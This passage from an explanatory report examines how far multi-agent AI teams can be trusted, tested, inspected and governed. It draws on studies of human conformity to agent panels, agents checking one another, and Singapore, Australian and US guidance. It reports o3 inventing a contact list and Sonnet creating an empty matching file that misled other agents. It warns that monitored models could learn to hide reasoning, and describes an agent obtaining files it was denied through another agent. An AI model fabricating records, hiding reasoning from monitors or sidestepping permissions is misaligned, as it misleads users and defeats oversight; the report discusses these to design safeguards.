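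A change to one component can affect the others. In the blind-trust test described earlier, switching to a stronger model made the system far less robust. After any change, the developer should at least repeat the full-team tests and the fault tests for every agent that receives the changed component's work. Clean runs of the old version shouldn't count toward the new version's total.

Nowaczyk suggests starting a staged release with simulated tools or read-only access. The merger team could first work alongside human analysts who don't see its reports, then write drafts for them, and only later produce reports that people spot-check. Rabanser and colleagues propose minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to regular use. The team also needs a way to recognize requests outside its tested use, as Al-Refai and colleagues recommend for critical systems. If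 a user asks about a bank, the software could send the request to an analyst.

Monitoring also has a sample-size problem. If 5% of reports contain a serious error and staff check one report in ten, they will find the first error after an average of 200 reports have been produced. For a firm that assesses 80 companies a year, that would take two and a half years. If staff check every report, the average falls to 20 reports, or about three months.

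## When trust is warranted

People may rely too much or too little on a merger team even if it does well in all these tests. One user might accept its report on a bank when the developer tested it only on manufacturers, while another might redo every report by hand despite excellent test results.

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to risk depending on someone or something. Reliance is an act, such as recommending a merger without opening the contract. Trustworthiness is a property of the system. An analyst short of time may rely on a report without trusting it, and a user may trust a system that doesn't deserve it. Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love*, an opinion column on AI agents, points out that only the user can grant trust, so developers can only offer evidence to justify it.

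Over-reliance is accepting work that the evidence doesn't support, and under-reliance is rejecting or redoing work that it does support. A good outcome doesn't settle which occurred, because a user who skips a necessary check may simply be lucky. Whether a check is necessary depends on the stakes as well as the error rate. If *e* is the chance of an error, *d* the chance that a check would catch it, *L* the loss it would cause and *c* the cost of checking, a check is worthwhile when

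*edL* > *c*.

Suppose a wrong debt figure would cost the firm $50,000, and a $100 check by an analyst would catch 80% of errors. The check pays for itself if the error rate is above 0.25%. By the rule given earlier, a tester would need about 1,200 error-free runs to show that the rate is below 0.25%.

Suppose three agents report that the largest customer can't end its contract after a change of ownership. The user trusts the team more and doesn't read the contract, although the team is no more trustworthy than before. The agents' agreement justifies skipping the contract only if it makes an error unlikely enough, which depends on whether they read the clause separately and how often they make the same mistake.

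A long, readable log can reassure a user who reads none of it, but it gives that user no evidence about the report. A user who follows the log to the quoted clause and compares the quotation with the contract does have such evidence. A complete log can also cause under-reliance, because it shows the agents' mistakes as well as their corrections. A user who sees a mistake may reject the report even though the correction made it sound.

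### How people respond to several agents

Several agents can sway people more than a single agent can, even when they add no information. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, analyzed discussions that 93 people had with one, three or five agents about self-driving cars and violent video games. The arguments were the same in every condition, divided among the agents when there were several. When the agents disagreed with the participants, people in the three-agent group moved 0.51 points toward the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people who talked with one agent moved 0.16 points away from it.

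Five agents shifted people's opinions no more than three did, and the effect appeared for video games but not for self-driving cars. When the agents agreed with participants, opinions became more extreme with five agents than with three. That comparison is less reliable because the five-agent group was about seven years younger on average, and younger participants were easier to influence.

These topics have no agreed answers, so the study can't show whether people relied on the agents too much. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) used questions with known answers. In an online experiment, 348 people in Japan predicted whether a person earned over $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They answered 50 questions each, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers and could then change their answers. Each adviser was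 right 70% of the time, while participants averaged 64% before they saw any advice.

Three advisers improved accuracy more than one did on the income task (73.7%, compared with 70.6%) and the dating task, but the difference was not significant on the reoffending task. Five advisers did not improve accuracy significantly more than one on any task.

The table shows the average rate at which participants switched to the answer of a three-adviser panel after initially disagreeing with the panel's majority.

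| Task | Right panel, unanimous | Right panel, split | Wrong panel, unanimous | Wrong panel, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

Unanimity made people more likely to accept good advice, but also more likely to give up a correct answer of their own. On the reoffending and dating tasks, they followed unanimous panels about as readily when the panels were wrong as when they were right. Tsuchiya and Baba call this over-reliance. But participants couldn't tell which unanimous panels were wrong, and following them raised accuracy overall on these two tasks, so it may have been sensible to follow them even though this sometimes led to errors.

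Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing dissent because a single dissenter among five advisers reduced the pressure to conform. Their results give this advice mixed support, since dissent made people rely on the advisers less but not more wisely. In the reoffending task, one dissenter cut how often people switched to a correct majority from 68% to 35%, but did not significantly improve their resistance to a wrong one.

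The timing of agreement also matters. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people in Britain and the United States chatted with three GPT-4o agents. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one opposed and two supported. In the third, the two supporters changed sides one after the other.

On factual statements, constant opposition changed opinions faster and further than gradual conversion did, by 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations. It also raised confidence sooner than gradual conversion did. By the end, participants in the gradual conversion group were 0.77 standard deviations more confident than those who had faced a lone dissenter. Effects on value judgments were smaller and less consistent.

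The figures for opinion change include movement in either direction, and some participants hardened their original view because the agents seemed to apply coordinated pressure. Others dismissed the supportive agents as "yes-men" and took the dissenter more seriously. Lee and Lee suggest that interfaces show whether agents share tools, memory or sources, but the experiment didn't test this. It also had no single-agent condition.

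*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reviews earlier experiments with robots, which had mixed results. One found no significant conformity to a group of robots, another found conformity, and a third found it in children but not in adults. In a further experiment, watching a robot persuade another agent changed people's liking for a topic more than direct persuasion did. A user who watches the merger agents debate may therefore find their conclusion more convincing than if they read it in a report.

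This evidence applies only indirectly to working teams of agents. Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers were simple statistical models with explanations written by GPT-4o, and none of the experiments had agents divide up a task. The experiments also didn't vary how confident the advisers sounded, though Tsuchiya and Baba cite earlier work in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced over-reliance. The most useful experiment would give people reports from a team and from a single agent, with known error rates, and measure how often they checked each.

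### What inspection can establish

The fifth premise of the case for teams is that people can inspect a modular system piece by piece. Nowaczyk illustrates this with a system that diagnoses faults in the electric power systems of service vehicles. When a vehicle overheats, a planner suggests a cause and a response. A verifier compares the suggestion with known faults and company policy. Ordinary software checks the format of each command and runs a simulation before anything happens to the vehicle. A supervising component can then approve a reversible cut in power. If any check fails, the system makes no change to the vehicle and alerts a person.

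A planning mistake can reach the vehicle only by passing these checks. Each component has only the permissions it needs. The system also logs every step, so an engineer can replay the episode and find which check failed to stop the mistake.

Reid and colleagues give an example of how a fixed message format can prevent a mistake. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes on the request in ordinary prose, and the booking agent assumes that the traveler is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to fill in a form, the boxes for departure airport and cabin class would be empty, and the booking agent would ask for the missing details before booking.

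Much of this case supports modular software in general rather than teams in particular. Nowaczyk's diagnostic system is described as a single agent surrounded by checks, and a developer could put the same checks around one model that writes the whole merger report. Teams do have an advantage in permissions. A developer can give each specialist different tools, while a single agent may need access to all of them, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, a Singapore government agency. The merger team's news agent could search the web without being able to open confidential files.

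A fixed format can be used to check only what its designer thought to include. A form with a box for debt but none for the user's conditions would pass even if it didn't mention the largest customer. Nowaczyk also recommends that agents send each other only summaries or structured facts, which helps contain faults. But the handoff experiments showed that summaries can lose the conditions that matter.

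The volume of records is another obstacle. If four agents each take 50 actions for one merger report, and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each action, the review takes 100 minutes. Reid and colleagues warn that people who face too much of this work start approving actions by reflex. They recommend adding known errors to the reviewers' queue and comparing how many errors the reviewers catch under a normal workload with how many they catch when they have plenty of time. A firm that counts human review as a safeguard should know both numbers.

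Even a complete log may not show which agent was responsible for a failure. Suppose the filings agent describes the customer clause as unusual, the news agent reports an unconfirmed rumor that the customer is unhappy, and the writer leaves out both as minor. Each decision is defensible, yet the report misses the main risk. Reid and colleagues call this "diffuse causation" and conclude that one can attribute such a failure only to the agents as a group. Better methods for finding the decisive error, such as those described earlier, can't help if no single error was decisive.

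A log is also better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it. It can show that the filings agent opened page 212 and sent a particular message. The agent's written reasoning is less dependable, because the model may act on a different strategy from the one it writes down. Reid and colleagues still consider this reasoning one of the best tools for monitoring agents, since it is part of how the model works out what to do. They warn developers not to use the monitor's scores in training, because doing so could teach models to hide what the monitor looks for.

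Records can even mislead the agents themselves. In AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a workspace, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look it up, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Reid and colleagues suggest labeling every shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it. Anyone inspecting the workspace could then tell a source from an agent's guess.

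### How far agents check one another

The more agents check each other's work, the less a person has to, so it matters when the agents stop checking. Yujiao Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured when they stop, using a game for four agents. Each agent has the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes if an agent volunteers the correct password, which is made up of all four answers. Checking another agent's puzzle costs one of an agent's four coins. An agent that volunteers a wrong password dies, and if nobody volunteers in a round, one agent dies at random.

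Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and Chen scripted the fourth to be right or wrong on a schedule. "Trust" here means only that agents check less because of what happened in earlier games. To measure it, Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of those games. The table gives the average number of checks per game, excluding games where the scripted agent was wrong.

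| Model | No memory of earlier games | Teammate always right | Teammate wrong in first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

With a reliable teammate, the four more capable models checked roughly 60% to 85% less. The two smaller models changed how much they checked by far less. The decline was generally smaller when the teammate failed in the first game, though Sonnet's average was the same either way. When the teammate failed twice after three good games, Opus and Sonnet began to check more again.

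The models also differed in whom they checked after a failure. After one early mistake, GPT-5.1 raised the share of its checks aimed at the agent responsible from 7% to 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 3% to 28%. Opus and Sonnet continued to spread their checks across the team. After two failures in a row, they aimed over half of their checks at the agent responsible, but two failures several games apart had a much weaker effect, even though the number of failures was the same.

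The capable models cut back on checking within a few games, which is very little evidence by the standards of the previous section. Three games without an error rule out only failure rates above 63%, and ten rule out only rates above 26%. Agents might reasonably expect a teammate to get simple arithmetic right, so early trust was less reckless here than it would be with company filings. In the merger team, a writer that stopped checking the filings agent after ten good reports could miss an error in that agent's first report on a bank.

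Chen concludes that requiring as much checking as possible isn't a safe policy. GPT-5.1 had the highest score in every condition and Gemini 2.5 Flash the lowest, and 99% of Flash's deaths happened because nobody volunteered. But agents in the game die for waiting, while a merger team can usually take another hour, so the scores don't show how much checking is right elsewhere. The samples were small, with five runs per model for the reliable teammate and ten for each pattern of failures.

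A developer can measure these habits before deployment, as Chen recommends, and can also avoid depending on them. Ordinary code could send a fixed share of the filings agent's figures for checking, even if its record is good, and raise the share after a failure.

### Who answers for a failure

An agent can't lose its job or pay damages, so a person or organization has to answer for what it does. Reid and colleagues distinguish between which agent caused a failure and who authorized that agent. An investigator may identify the agent and still not find anyone accountable, for example because several departments ran it through one shared account. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running agent its own identity, linked to a named owner. An organization can also assign responsibility by role in advance, so that someone is answerable even when no single agent caused the failure.

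How far an organization can control a team depends on who runs the other agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of governance.

| Tier | Who can impose controls | Basis for trust | Merger example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organization, over every agent | All agents have the same owner | The firm runs all four agents |
| Federated | Each organization over its own agents, plus a shared framework | An agreement and shared infrastructure | The target company's agent supplies documents under agreed terms |
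| Open | Each organization over its own agents, with no central authority | Verification of each interaction, or no trust at all | The news agent receives a claim from an unknown agent online |

In the singular tier, the firm can change or stop any agent, so it can't use a lack of authority as an excuse. Reid and colleagues treat a firm and the vendor it rents a model from as jointly deploying one agent. In the federated tier, the participants can agree in advance on how to divide liability and settle disputes. In the open tier there may be no such agreement, and the firm's main protection is to verify what it receives and limit what its own agents can do.

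A system can change tier without its owner noticing. The merger team may send questions to the target company, assuming a person will answer. If the target uses an agent to reply, the team becomes part of a larger system that the firm doesn't fully control, and the firm's tests of its own four agents no longer cover all the agents involved.

Agents inside one firm can also give each other access that the firm deliberately withheld. Suppose the news agent can't open confidential files but asks the filings agent to send one. If the filings agent treats the request as authorized because it came from another of the firm's agents, the news agent gets a file it wasn't allowed to open. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at each sensitive action and narrowing permissions each time an agent delegates work.

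### Advice and duties

Official guidance in 2026 generally recommends that people remain accountable and that organizations test agents before and after release. Singapore's framework, which IMDA updated to version 1.5 in May and June, advises organizations to divide responsibilities clearly among staff and vendors. It also recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether that approval still works. Suggested measures include how often reviewers overrule the agents and how long they take to respond, since a reviewer who approves every merger report within seconds is probably not reading the reports.

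IMDA recommends testing agents before deployment to check whether they complete the whole task, follow policy and use tools correctly. It also advises releasing them gradually and adding controls on small changes as systems become more complex. IMDA is developing separate guidelines for testing applications built with agents, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from the country's digital ministry, MDDI.

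In a report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues advise developers of agent teams to assemble the complete system in a closed environment, start with few agents and limited actions, and make the tests more realistic in stages. They also recommend fault injection. They acknowledge that existing methods rely on simplified simulations, so a wide gap remains between what developers test and what happens in use.

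In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). Its aims include technical standards for agents' identity, security and ability to work together. The law firm Pillsbury lists testing, evaluation and assurance among the initiative's areas and expects it may lead to guidance that influences what buyers require, but the initiative does not itself set how many tests a team of agents must pass.

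All of this is advice. Singapore's framework collects good practices, and the Australian report explicitly leaves the choice of controls to the organization that deploys the agents. Duties come from other sources, such as the rules that already govern financial firms or the terms of a contract, which can make the advice binding. If the merger firm buys its agents from a vendor, the contract could require the vendor to keep complete logs, announce every change of model and repeat the agreed tests before the new version goes into use.
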